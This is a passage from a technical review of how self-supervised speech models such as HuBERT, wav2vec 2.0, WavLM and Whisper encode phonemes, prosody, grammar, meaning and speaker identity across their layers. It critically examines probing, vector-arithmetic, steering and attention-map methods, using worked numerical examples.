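Most layer profiles describe finished models. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base from scratch and probed every layer at intermediate checkpoints. They used probes with one small hidden layer instead of correlation measures. The scores below are for the best layer at each point:

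| Property (score) | After 100 updates | End, HuBERT | End, wav2vec 2.0 | Best layer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch ($R^2$) | 0.82 (after 10,000) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 in both |
| Phone boundaries (F1) | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 4 and 1 |
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range (F1) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 7 and 5 |
| Word stress (F1) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 7 and 8 |
| Phoneme identity (F1) | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9 and 8 |

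F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the probe detects. Pitch and phone boundaries were decodable almost immediately, while phoneme identity became decodable more gradually. Tanibata and colleagues tested whether models learn prosody before individual speech sounds, as infants seem to. The results contradict this, since boundaries between sounds came early and word stress kept improving in HuBERT for most of training. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order depends on how directly one can read a property from the sound.

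The early scores should be treated with some caution, because a network is close to random after 100 updates. The boundary test accepts errors of one frame in either direction, and phones in TIMIT, the speech collection used, last about four frames on average. A rough calculation suggests that a detector that placed a boundary every four frames, without any audio, would have an F1 of 0.55 to 0.7. Much of the early boundary score may therefore come from the scoring rule. The stress result is based on only 4.6 minutes of speech.

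HuBERT's phoneme peak also moved between its two rounds of training. The second round starts again from random weights, so the two can be compared after equal amounts of training. After 250,000 updates, the best layer was 5 in the first round and 9 in the second, which agrees with Huo and Dunbar's finding that the targets determine the profile. The exact layer numbers are uncertain, because each model was trained only once and layer 5 led by less than 0.002. Averages over several layers are better evidence. Between the end of the first round and the end of the second, the average for layers 10–12 rose from 0.61 to 0.74, while layers 1–3 stayed at 0.67–0.68. A linear probe showed the same shift.

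Unlike Tanibata and colleagues, De Heer Kloots and colleagues used a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on environmental sounds instead of speech as a baseline. The speech models outscored the baseline on most measures after about 10,000 training updates, but took about 25,000 to do so on parts of speech and about 50,000 on sentence structure.

### Grammar

*Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) used two probing methods to look for grammar in self-supervised models and in models trained to match speech with images. It found grammar most clearly in the middle layers, and more explicitly in models with more parameters. This fits the layer profiles for words, but a good score for grammar can have simpler causes.

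The structural probe, which de Heer Kloots and colleagues used, illustrates the problem. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "You left the bat outside", the words "you", "bat" and "outside" depend on "left", and "the" depends on "bat". The probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between them in the tree:

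$$\|(r_i - r_j)B\|^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

"You" and "the", for instance, are three steps apart. The analyst then rebuilds a tree from the distances and counts how many of the true links it contains. Joining each word to the next, without using any grammar, would get two of the example's four links right, "you–left" and "the–bat", for a score of 50%.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared their results with those for trees that only join neighbouring words, and report that the scores reflect some real grammatical structure. But at layer 6 of first-round HuBERT, the scores for parts of speech and sentence structure were no better than those of their baseline, a model trained on environmental sounds. That model cannot have learned Dutch grammar, so the probes must have used other cues. For example, articles and prepositions are usually short and unstressed, so a probe can identify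 their part of speech even if the model knows no Dutch.

Only the encoding of sentence structure improved consistently when training continued from 100,000 to 200,000 updates. It may develop late because the model first has to tell words apart. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose to test this by suppressing information about word form during training and checking whether the model still learns sentence structure.

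### Does Whisper's encoder represent meaning?

Meaning is harder to isolate than grammar, because words with related meanings often sound alike. Glazer and colleagues synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained linear probes on the states of Whisper's encoder to distinguish between two categories. Accuracy rose with depth and averaged 85.6% over 66 pairs in the last layer, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that the encoder represents meaning as well as sound.

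The numbers in the text and the appendix are inconsistent. Sixty-six pairs require twelve categories, but the appendix lists eleven, which make 55 pairs, and describes results for 47. It also gives the encoder states 768 dimensions, although those of Whisper-large-v3 have 1,280. Four of the five category averages in the appendix are below 85.6%. The best individual scores, 93.3%, 96.7% and 100%, match 28, 29 and 30 correct answers out of 30, so each probe was probably tested on about 30 words, and one word would change its score by about 3.3 points.

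The probes are unlikely to have succeeded by recognising individual words alone. Each category had 50 terms, so a pair had 100, and 30 test items would be a normal share if each term was recorded once. In that case, none of the test words appeared in the training data, so memorising the training words would not have helped.

Word form is a more plausible explanation. Many English names of countries end in "-ia" or "-land", many professions end in "-er" or "-ist", and most common body parts have a single syllable. A probe can learn such patterns from 35 examples per category and apply them to new words. These three categories had the highest averages in the appendix, at 91.2%, 84.2% and 82.7%. Academic subjects are a counterexample. Endings such as "-ology" and "-ics" should make them easy to identify, but they averaged only 73.0%.

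Word length is another possible cue, because Glazer and colleagues averaged the encoder's states over time, and the average depends on how much of Whisper's 30-second window contains speech. The rise in accuracy with depth doesn't rule this out, since information about word form can also become easier to extract in higher layers. A classifier trained only on each word's phones and duration would show how much accuracy these cues can provide without Whisper.

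Pasad and colleagues included baselines of this kind in their 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0. They averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences and checked whether words that people judge similar had similar vectors. Layer 15 of the Large model did best. It beat a baseline that compares spellings and another that uses vectors for how words sound, but did worse than GloVe and than a speech model trained specifically to learn word meaning. This is better evidence than the category test that hidden states encode some meaning, although it concerns a different model.

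Homophones are a stricter test because they have the same phones. De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran ABX trials on Dutch pairs such as "brigade" and its plural "brigaden", which can sound the same. However, many of the pairs differ only in number or tense, so grammatical context may be enough to separate them. The researchers also acknowledge that speakers may pronounce such words slightly differently.

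### What a peak means

A property can score highest at a later layer than the one that computes it, because each hidden state is a running sum of everything that earlier layers added, and the score depends on the whole sum. Suppose layer 4 adds +1 to some coordinate for voiced consonants and −1 for voiceless ones, and the coordinate already contains unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier that reads this coordinate is right 69% of the time. If layer 9 then removes the unrelated variation, accuracy rises to 100%, so the score peaks at layer 9 even though layer 4 detected the voicing.

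A falling curve is just as ambiguous. Later layers may have erased the property, or they may have added larger signals that hide it from a measure like CKA. Attention may also have spread the information over other frames, which Pasad and colleagues call de-localisation. A measure that uses only the frames of one phone or word would show this as a loss.

The choice of measure alone can move the peak. In Pasad's thesis, the phone profile of data2vec Base, another self-supervised model, had two peaks when measured with CCA. CKA and mutual information both gave a single peak at layer 4, followed by a steady decline, and linear classifiers scored well through the middle and late layers. But for word identity in wav2vec 2.0 Base, all the measures gave similar profiles, which is a good sign that the peak does not depend on the method.

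The pooling method has a similar effect. If each frame in an early layer represents only its own phone, the average over "bat" contains [b], [æ] and [t], which distinguishes it from "dog" but not from "tab". The centre frame contains only [æ], which also occurs in "man" and "cap". Once attention has brought information about the whole word into the centre frame, both methods can identify the word. Centre pooling would therefore show word identity rising at a later layer than mean pooling would, even with the same hidden states.

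Many peaks are also too flat to mean much. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), a study of speech recognisers, measures the width of a peak as the share of layers that score at least 70% of the maximum $s_f$:

$$w_f = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{l=0}^{L} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{score}_f(l) \ge 0.7\, s_f\big]$$

By this standard, HuBERT's phoneme peak at layer 9 in Tanibata and colleagues' results covers nearly the whole Transformer, since the maximum is 0.76 and even the lowest three layers average 0.68. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark for recognising the content of recordings, compares all 32 layers of Whisper's encoder. The middle layers often ranked highest, but choosing the best layer typically improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

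The same property can also peak at very different depths in related models. In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, speaker gender peaked on average 34% of the way up twelve Whisper models and 15% of the way up five other Transformer recognisers. Glazer and colleagues' gender probe did best at layer 25 of 32, or 78% of the way up. Differences in recordings, probes and pooling could all contribute to the gap.

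Choosing the best of many layers biases scores upward, so it also inflates the advantage of pre-trained models over spectral features, which have only one layer. Khaous and Wisniewski compared models at matched relative depth instead and found that this selection accounted for 46% of the apparent advantage.

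## Directions and subspaces: how speech sounds are arranged

A layer profile shows at which layers phones become easy to identify, but not how their representations are arranged. Each phone could have its own region of the space, with no regular relation to the rest. Alternatively, the step from [p] to [b] could be the same as the step from [t] to [d], because both pairs differ only in voicing. An analyst could then estimate that step from a few familiar consonants and use it to recognise a voiced consonant missing from the labelled data.

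### A property as a direction

Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the name covers at least three claims. Applied to voicing, the first is that the differences between voiced and voiceless partners all point in the same direction. The second is that a linear probe can detect voicing. The third is that adding a fixed vector to a hidden state changes the voicing of the output and nothing else.

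*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes a more ambitious version, in which every hidden state is a sum of a few almost orthogonal directions. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without labels. Modell and colleagues argue that some properties correspond to curved surfaces instead.

With labels, the simplest estimate of a direction is a difference of means. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of voiced consonants in a dataset, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of voiceless ones, and $r_i$ the pooled hidden state of consonant $i$, the voicing vector is

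$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{V}} r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{U}} r_i.$$

This vector usually differs from the weights of a linear probe. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v^\top$. Suppose that voicing affects only the first of two coordinates, so $v = (1, 0)$, and that unrelated variation has variance 1 in each coordinate and correlation 0.8 between them. The probe's weights are then proportional to $(1, -0.8)$. The second coordinate contains no information about voicing by itself, but subtracting part of it cancels some of the noise in the first.

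*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the difference of means $v$ and the probe weights $w$ are different kinds of mathematical object. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every hidden state $h$ into $hA$, then $v$ becomes $vA$, but the probe weights must become $A^{-1}w$ to give the same scores. This change of coordinates preserves the product $vw$ but can change the cosine between $v$ and $w$.

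A difference of means also includes whatever else distinguishes the two groups. Among the consonants [p], [t], [k], [b], [d], [g], [m] and [n], two of the five voiced ones are nasal and none of the voiceless ones are, so if the features add up, the "voicing" vector includes 0.4 times the nasality vector. A regression on all features at once would separate voicing from nasality.

### Arithmetic with speech sounds

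In 2013, researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Choi and colleagues adapted this test to phones. They used PanPhon to find sets of four phones, such as [b], [p], [d] and [t], in which the first differs from the second in exactly the same features as the third differs from the fourth. The vector for [b] should then resemble [d] − [t] + [p].

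They drew random recordings of each phone and computed the average cosine between [b] and its prediction. An analogy counts as a success if this average is higher than the similarity between [b] and other phones, and lower than the similarity between two recordings of [b]:

$$\overline{\cos}(r_b, r_{\text{other}}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b,\; r_d - r_t + r_p) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_b, r_b')$$

The 99% confidence intervals of the three averages must not overlap. TIMIT provided 236 sets of four phones and VoxAngeles 468. The models were the Large versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, all trained only on English. For comparison, Choi and colleagues used mel spectrograms and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the shape of the spectrum. The table gives success rates at each model's best layer:

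| Representation | TIMIT | VoxAngeles |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| MFCC, phone cut out of the audio first | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's result on VoxAngeles is the most impressive, since 68% of those sets contain at least one phone that does not occur in TIMIT's English. The other models' advantage over MFCCs is less certain. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing MFCCs, these simple acoustic features did better than wav2vec 2.0 on both datasets and better than HuBERT on VoxAngeles. They suspect the improvement comes from normalising the loudness of each phone separately. They did not report results for an untrained network, so the comparison does not separate the effects of training and architecture.

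### How hard the test is to pass

The success criterion does not require [b] to be the phone closest to the prediction. It may not even require the arithmetic to help. Suppose that the average vector of every phone has length 1, that each recording adds independent noise of squared length $N$, and that the arithmetic works perfectly for the averages. The prediction combines three recordings and so contains three times the noise, which gives an expected cosine of about

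$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+N)(1+3N)}}.$$

With $N = 1$, a cosine of 0.8 between the averages of [b] and [p], and a cosine of 0.5 between [b] and the average other phone, the test would produce these values:

| Compared with a recording of [b] | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| another recording of [b] | 0.50 |
| [p], with nothing added | 0.40 |
| [d] − [t] + [p] | 0.35 |
| another phone | 0.25 |

Leaving [p] unchanged would also count as a success, and would score higher than perfect arithmetic. A success rate of 94% could therefore come from a space in which similar phones are merely close together. A better test would compare the prediction with [p] and [d] alone, using averages over many recordings to reduce the noise.

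However, the criterion is too strict in spaces where all phones share a large common component, because their cosines are then all close to 1. With $N = 0.1$ and a cosine of 0.95 between the averages of different phones, a perfect analogy scores 0.84 and a random other phone 0.86, so the analogy fails. Choi and colleagues found that cosines approached 1 for MFCCs and in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0. The low success rates in these spaces may be partly due to this common component.

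In a second test, Choi and colleagues checked whether the difference [b] − [p] is more similar to [d] − [t] than to differences between mismatched phones. Subtraction cancels any component the phones have in common, and a model can no longer succeed by leaving [p] unchanged. The self-supervised models again did better than the spectral features, although only 36 of the TIMIT sets and 112 of the VoxAngeles sets were usable. This result is stronger evidence for shared directions than the headline success rates.

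In the first test, HuBERT and WavLM have their highest success rates in the last layer, after a sudden rise, whereas the second test usually gives the highest scores in the middle layers. The final normalisation could explain this difference, since some software applies it only to the last hidden state. If the normalisation's gains shrink a component that all phones share, the first test becomes easier and the second hardly changes. Applying the same normalisation to the other layers would test this explanation.

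Bharadwaj and colleagues used the vectors for a more demanding task, identifying phones. They projected each WavLM frame onto a vector for every phonological feature, then chose the phone in PanPhon whose features best matched the projections. To be chosen, the correct phone had to match better than every other phone, including those absent from the training data. They measured feature error rate, which counts a nearly correct phone as a small error. On VoxAngeles, with the true phone boundaries given, it was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that do not. Vectors estimated from only eighteen TIMIT utterances, less than a minute of speech, were almost as good as those estimated from the full training set.

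These directions do not capture everything WavLM can use to recognise phones. On TIMIT, the method had an error rate of 22.9 with its own boundaries and 11.1 with the true ones, while a version of WavLM that Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned on TIMIT reached 7.2. On VoxAngeles, the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than the method (22.4 against 24.3).

### Changing a sound by adding a vector

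If voicing is a direction, moving a hidden state along it should change how voiced the sound is. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's last-layer hidden states back into audio. They then added a multiple of a phonological vector to every frame of one phone,

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \lambda v,$$

and left the rest of the utterance unchanged. For each of eight vectors they modified 3,000 utterances, with $\lambda$ chosen at random between −5 and 5. At $\lambda = 1$, the shift equals the average difference between sounds with and without the feature.

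They measured the result with standard acoustic software. Vowels made with a high tongue position have a low first formant, so adding the "high" vector should lower it. The changes went in the expected direction for all eight features and increased steadily with $\lambda$, though not linearly. Some effects levelled off when the sound already had the property. The vectors also changed timing. Increasing the voicing of [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier, and adding the nasal vector weakened the burst of [b] and introduced a low murmur like that of [m]. The results were nearly the same with a multilingual vocoder and languages that were not used to estimate the vectors.

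The vocoder might contribute to these changes, since it learned what voiced and voiceless sounds are like from hundreds of hours of speech. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some effects may be specific to it. Two checks reduce this concern. Resynthesis with $\lambda = 0$ left the acoustic measurements almost unchanged. Vectors computed from MFCCs also had little or no effect on a vocoder trained on MFCCs, so the vocoder cannot produce these changes from just any speech representation.

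Choi and colleagues also conclude that WavLM represents voicing as a matter of degree. The steady changes are weak evidence for this, because a vocoder is a continuous function. Even if WavLM's hidden states formed separate voiced and voiceless clusters, moving gradually from one to the other would probably produce intermediate sounds. A better test would use natural recordings in which voicing begins at different times and check whether the projection onto $v$ follows the measured timing.

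The "voicing" vector also differs from the vector for a single pair of phones, such as [d] − [t]. Single-pair vectors had a cosine of only about 0.5 with those from the full dataset, although each phone had hundreds of recordings. Choi and colleagues attribute this to pairs that differ in several features. The full-dataset vector also mixes voicing with other features, because nasals are all sonorant and almost all voiced. Choi and colleagues found that the vectors for nasal, sonorant and voiced consonants resemble one another, and regard this as a meaningful phonological pattern. But the three groups share many of the same phones, so their difference vectors would probably be similar in any representation that distinguishes phones.

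### Several phones in one frame

Because of attention, the vector for one frame may describe more than one phone. In a follow-up, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) repeated the analogy test with the single frame at the centre of each phone (*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*). They grouped the frames by the current phone, then by the previous phone and the next. In the later layers, some analogies held for both neighbours as well as for the current phone. Spectral features supported analogies only for the current phone, so the sound within the frame does not explain the analogies for its neighbours.

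This could cause confusion, because the same vector has to encode both whether the current sound is voiced and whether the previous one was. The word "outside" contains all four combinations of voiced and unvoiced in consecutive sounds. The hidden state contains $a\,u_0 + b\,u_{-1}$, where $a$ is 1 if the current sound is voiced and −1 if not, $b$ is the same for the previous sound, and $u_0$ and $u_{-1}$ are the corresponding voicing directions.

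| Sound in "outside" | $a$ | $b$ | Both directions equal | Directions orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [t] after [aʊ] | −1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 1) |
| [s] after [t] | −1 | −1 | −2 | (−1, −1) |
| [aɪ] after [s] | 1 | −1 | 0 | (1, −1) |
| [d] after [aɪ] | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |

With a single shared direction, [t] and [aɪ] both get a value of 0, so the vector can't be used to tell them apart. Orthogonal directions avoid this because the first coordinate gives the voicing of the current sound whatever came before it.

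A linear reader can still isolate $a$ when the two directions are not exactly orthogonal. If their cosine is $c$, it can measure along a line perpendicular to $u_{-1}$. The signal along that line shrinks to $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of its original size, while the noise stays the same. The signal loss is 2% at $c = 0.2$ and 56% at $c = 0.9$.

For each of eight features, Choi and colleagues computed separate vectors for the current phone and for the two phones on either side. In WavLM's last layer, vectors for different positions had much lower cosine similarity than vectors for the same position. Vectors were also shorter for phones farther from the current one. A frame therefore represents its own phone strongly and its neighbours more weakly, in roughly separate subspaces.

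Choi and colleagues then followed the cosines across phone boundaries. When a voiced consonant follows a voiceless sound, frames before the boundary should match the direction for "the next sound is voiced", and frames after it should match the direction for "this sound is voiced". On average, the two curves crossed at the boundary marked by TIMIT's annotators. Choi and colleagues infer that the model organises context by phones rather than by a fixed stretch of time. However, they averaged over phones of all lengths, and a fixed window of typical phone length might produce a similar crossing. Comparing short and long phones separately would show which explanation is right.

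Bharadwaj and colleagues used this structure to find boundaries. They predicted the features of the previous phone from the current frame and looked for places where the prediction matched the frames just before. Adding this signal to their detector raised the R-value slightly, from 77.6 to 78.7 on TIMIT and from 72.7 to 73.3 on VoxAngeles.

### Orthogonality by chance

Low cosines are normal in spaces with many dimensions. The cosine of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 1,024 dimensions of WavLM Large, the standard deviation is 0.031, so 95% of random pairs have a cosine between about −0.06 and 0.06. Eight features at five positions give 40 vectors and 780 pairs. If all the vectors were random, the largest cosine among the pairs would be only about 0.1.

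*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows how orthogonality can mislead. Park and colleagues had proposed a way to measure angles in text models under which independent concepts should be orthogonal. The paper applied a closely related method to meaningless categories of random objects and to an untrained output matrix, and found the same orthogonality. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out nearly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

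Real hidden states do not use all dimensions equally, which raises the level expected by chance. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_i$, random vectors with this distribution have cosines with a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If phonetic differences effectively occupied 24 dimensions, cosines between random directions in that space would typically be around 0.2. Whether a cosine of 0.1 is surprisingly low therefore depends on how many dimensions the differences occupy in the data. Random groupings of whole phones would be a better baseline than shuffled labels. Shuffling would not answer the question, because differences between shuffled groups mostly reflect sampling noise.

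Noise in the estimates also pushes cosines towards zero. If two estimates of the same vector each have a cosine of 0.5 with the true vector and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other is 0.25. In the earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues, 256 recordings per group were enough for a cosine close to 1 with the full estimate. But vectors for phones two positions away are shorter, so the same noise changes their direction more. Estimating each vector twice, from different speakers, would show how much of the apparent orthogonality is due to noise.

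The layer-by-layer comparison in the follow-up also does not isolate the effect of position. It compares the average for pairs from the same position and the same class (vowel or consonant) with the average for all other pairs. The first set includes "high" and "low", which are opposites by definition, and the second includes vowel–consonant pairs from the same position.

Low cosines rule out a single voicing direction for all positions, but they do not show that training pushed the directions apart, since random directions would keep the two facts separate almost as well.

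### Speakers and phones

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) compared speaker and phone directions in recurrent networks that learn to predict upcoming frames. They averaged the hidden states for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, then applied principal component analysis to each set of averages. In their largest model, which was 512-dimensional, the top 20 speaker directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.13 with their closest phone directions. For random directions, the closest of 39 would have an absolute cosine of about 0.11, so the speaker directions are about as orthogonal to the phone directions as chance predicts.

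Removing the speaker directions is more informative. For a direction $s$ of length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - (h s^\top)\, s.$$

After Liu and colleagues removed all 40 directions, a new speaker probe had an error rate of 82.3%, up from 0.45%, while the error rate of a phone probe rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. Guessing among 40 speakers would give an error rate of 97.5%, so some speaker information remained. Removing directions estimated from 251 other speakers had a smaller effect, giving a speaker error rate of 65.5%. It also reduced errors in an ABX test of phones across speakers from 4.11% to 3.80%. Two of the main directions reflected both the speaker's gender and the phone, so speaker and phone information were not perfectly separated.

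Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, extended the analysis to five Transformers, including the Base versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. They removed speaker directions one by one and measured how much of the variance between phone averages remained. All the trained models kept a large share. An untrained HuBERT also kept a fairly large share in its last layers, so part of the separation between speaker and phone information comes from the architecture and the sound itself. Within each trained model, phone probes tended to be more accurate in layers with greater separation. How evenly the phone averages were spread over many directions predicted probe accuracy better than separation did.

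Orthogonal averages do not imply that a hidden state is the sum of a phone vector and a speaker vector. If it were, one could convert a voice by adding a constant vector. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried this on the sixth layer of WavLM Large. They fitted maps from one speaker's hidden states to another's, turned the results into audio with a vocoder, and tested whether speaker-verification software could tell the converted speech from the target speaker's own. An error rate of 50% would mean that it could not.

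| Permitted change to the hidden states | Verification error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| adding a constant vector | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| rotation and reflection | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| any linear map | 31.8% | 5.4% |

All three kept the words intelligible (the original recordings had a word error rate of 4.1%). Adding a constant vector changed the voice noticeably but did not imitate the target well. Rotation came close to the best result. Speakers therefore seem to differ both in the average of their phones and in how the phones are arranged around it. However, a rotation in 1,024 dimensions has over 500,000 free parameters, while a constant vector has only 1,024, so some of the improvement may come from the rotation's greater flexibility.

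Kamper and colleagues also factored the hidden states of several speakers into a shared description of content and a separate linear map for each voice. Sixteen content dimensions were enough for a character error rate below 4%, but a convincing voice required about 100. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (2026) extends the method to new speakers, using as little as one utterance from the target voice.

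### Does the model read the direction?

A vocoder's response to the voicing vector shows that another network can use the information in that direction, but not that WavLM itself does. The resynthesis experiments changed the output of WavLM's last layer, so no later Transformer layer could process the change. In this respect the vocoder is a powerful nonlinear probe that outputs audio.

For a recogniser with a linear output layer, the check works like the earlier one for what an attention head copies. Let $w_b$ and $w_p$ be the output weights for the letters "b" and "p". Adding $\lambda v$ to the vector that enters the output layer changes the difference between their scores by

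$$\lambda\, v\,(w_b - w_p).$$

If this product is close to zero, the voicing vector has almost no effect on the output layer's choice between the two letters. The product also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix $A$ and the output weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves it unchanged: $(vA)(A^{-1}w) = vw$.

Cosines between vectors can depend on the choice of coordinates, even when that choice does not affect the model's output. Park and colleagues point out that training a text model fixes only the products between its final vectors and its output weights, so it does not determine one correct way to measure angles. Yao and colleagues add that the coordinate changes that leave the output unchanged differ across the network. In the residual stream of a pre-norm model, they are essentially rotations, which preserve angles. After the final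 normalisation, the gains can stretch individual coordinates and the next matrix can compensate, so the same model can have voicing vectors that are orthogonal in one version and not in another. If the last-layer states of WavLM are taken after this normalisation, the cosines between its position vectors partly depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

To find how a direction in an earlier layer affects the output, the researcher has to add the vector at that layer while the model runs and measure the change in the output. This effect can't be calculated with a single product, because the remaining blocks respond to the direction nonlinearly.

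## Attention analysis: which moments of speech inform which

A frame's hidden state can contain information about neighbouring phones because attention copies it between frames. An attention map is the table of one head's weights $\alpha_{ij}$, with one row for each attending frame $i$ and one column for each frame $j$ it can attend to. For the 99 frames of a two-second recording, HuBERT Large produces 384 maps (16 heads in each of 24 layers) with 9,801 weights each. Maps are easy to record and plot, and much early work on how information moves through speech models consisted of inspecting them.

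### Diagonal, vertical and global heads

Yang, Liu and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Self-Attention of Self-Supervised Audio Transformers*, compared the maps of three 12-layer models that learn to reconstruct masked stretches of a spectrogram. They found three typical patterns. In a diagonal map, each frame attends to frames close to it in time. In a vertical map, all frames attend to the same few positions, which appear as bright columns. A global map spreads its weight widely. Yang and colleagues scored each head for every pattern and averaged the scores over many utterances. For a single map $A$ whose row $A_q$ contains the weights of frame $q$, the scores are

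$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_q \mathrm{H}(A_q), \qquad V = -\mathrm{H}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_q A_q\Big), \qquad D = -\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{q,k} |q-k|\,A_{qk},$$

where $\mathrm{H}$ is entropy. Three extreme maps of 99 frames would have these scores (with natural logarithms):

| Map | Global score $G$ | Vertical score $V$ | Diagonal score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every frame attends only to itself | 0 | −4.6 | 0 |
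| every frame attends only to the middle frame | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| every frame spreads its weight equally | 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.33 |

Because the scores have different scales, Yang and colleagues ranked all heads on each score and labelled every head by its highest rank. This gives a label even to a head that fits no pattern well. *Probing self-attention in self-supervised speech models for cross-linguistic differences* (2024) uses the same scores and reports that some heads had mixed patterns.

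Some diagonal maps consisted of blocks, in which the frames in a run all attended to that same run. Yang and colleagues suspected that the blocks corresponded to phonemes. From each model, they picked by eye one head with clear blocks and used it to find phoneme boundaries in TIMIT. The best of these heads reached an R-value of 80.0, against 76.7 for MFCCs. So a head can follow phoneme boundaries, but these hand-picked examples do not show how common such heads are.

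For the vertical and global heads, the attention weights between each pair of phonemes were added up and corrected for how often the pair occurs. Some heads attended more to silence, some attended more to the phoneme of the attending frame, and others attended less to one or the other. Removing heads showed that the diagonal ones mattered most. A head's largest attention weight did not always reflect its importance.

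### Lower and upper layers of recognisers

In *Understanding the Role of Self Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition*, Shim, Choi and Sung (2022) found a clearer division by depth in a 16-layer Conformer (a Transformer with an extra convolution in each layer) that they had trained to transcribe English. In layers 1 to 8, frames tended to attend to similar sounds anywhere in the recording, such as [s] to [z] or one nasal to another. They call this phonetic localisation. In layers 9 to 16, heads attended mostly to nearby frames. They call this linguistic localisation because they believe these layers gather local material for the transcript.

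Their measure of diagonality is an integral, which simplifies to

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{|i-j|}{T-1}.$$

Apart from a factor of $T/(T-1)$, this measure is one plus Yang's $D$. Yet Yang and colleagues found each type of head spread fairly evenly over the layers. The measure cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the models. A recogniser has to produce text from its top layer, while Yang's models had to reconstruct a spectrogram.

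Phoneme classifiers trained on the Conformer's layers support the division. Their accuracy rose from 53.8% before the first layer to 81.7% at layer 8 and then fell. But each layer also contains a convolution and feed-forward blocks, which could account for some of the rise. Shim and colleagues also trained models in which several adjacent layers shared one attention map. Recognition was as good or slightly better, which suggests that neighbouring layers do not need separate maps.

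Other experiments suggest that many attention maps depend more on position than on what the speaker says. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) also found that attention in recognisers becomes more diagonal in higher layers. Encoders trained without attention in the upper layers were no less accurate. In *On the Locality of Attention in Direct Speech Translation* (Alastruey, Ferrando and colleagues, 2022), a model with attention over a limited window matched the original model with full attention. In *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough* (Wu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), a model that started with a preset collection of attention weights got comparable results. A diagonal attention map is therefore weak evidence that a head does anything specific to language.

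### A large weight on a small vector

An attention map doesn't show the vectors that a head copies. For example, the French plural "livres" (books) sounds the same as the singular "livre", so a recogniser that transcribes "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") has to infer the final "s" from the article "les". Suppose a head updates a frame of "livres" and can attend to a pause, "les" and the frame itself. Let $u_j = v_j W_O$ be the vector the head would add if it put all its weight on frame $j$.

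| Attended frame | Weight | $u_j$ | Weight × $u_j$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pause | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| "les" | 0.15 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 |
| "livres" itself | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 |

The "les" frame contributes a vector almost four times as long as the pause's, and it is the only frame that changes the second coordinate. An attention map would instead suggest that this head draws mainly on the pause.

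Attention maps can also make heads look more alike than they are. Mohebbi and colleagues cite a study of Conformers in which different heads attended to largely the same frames but had very different value vectors.

### Many weight patterns, one output

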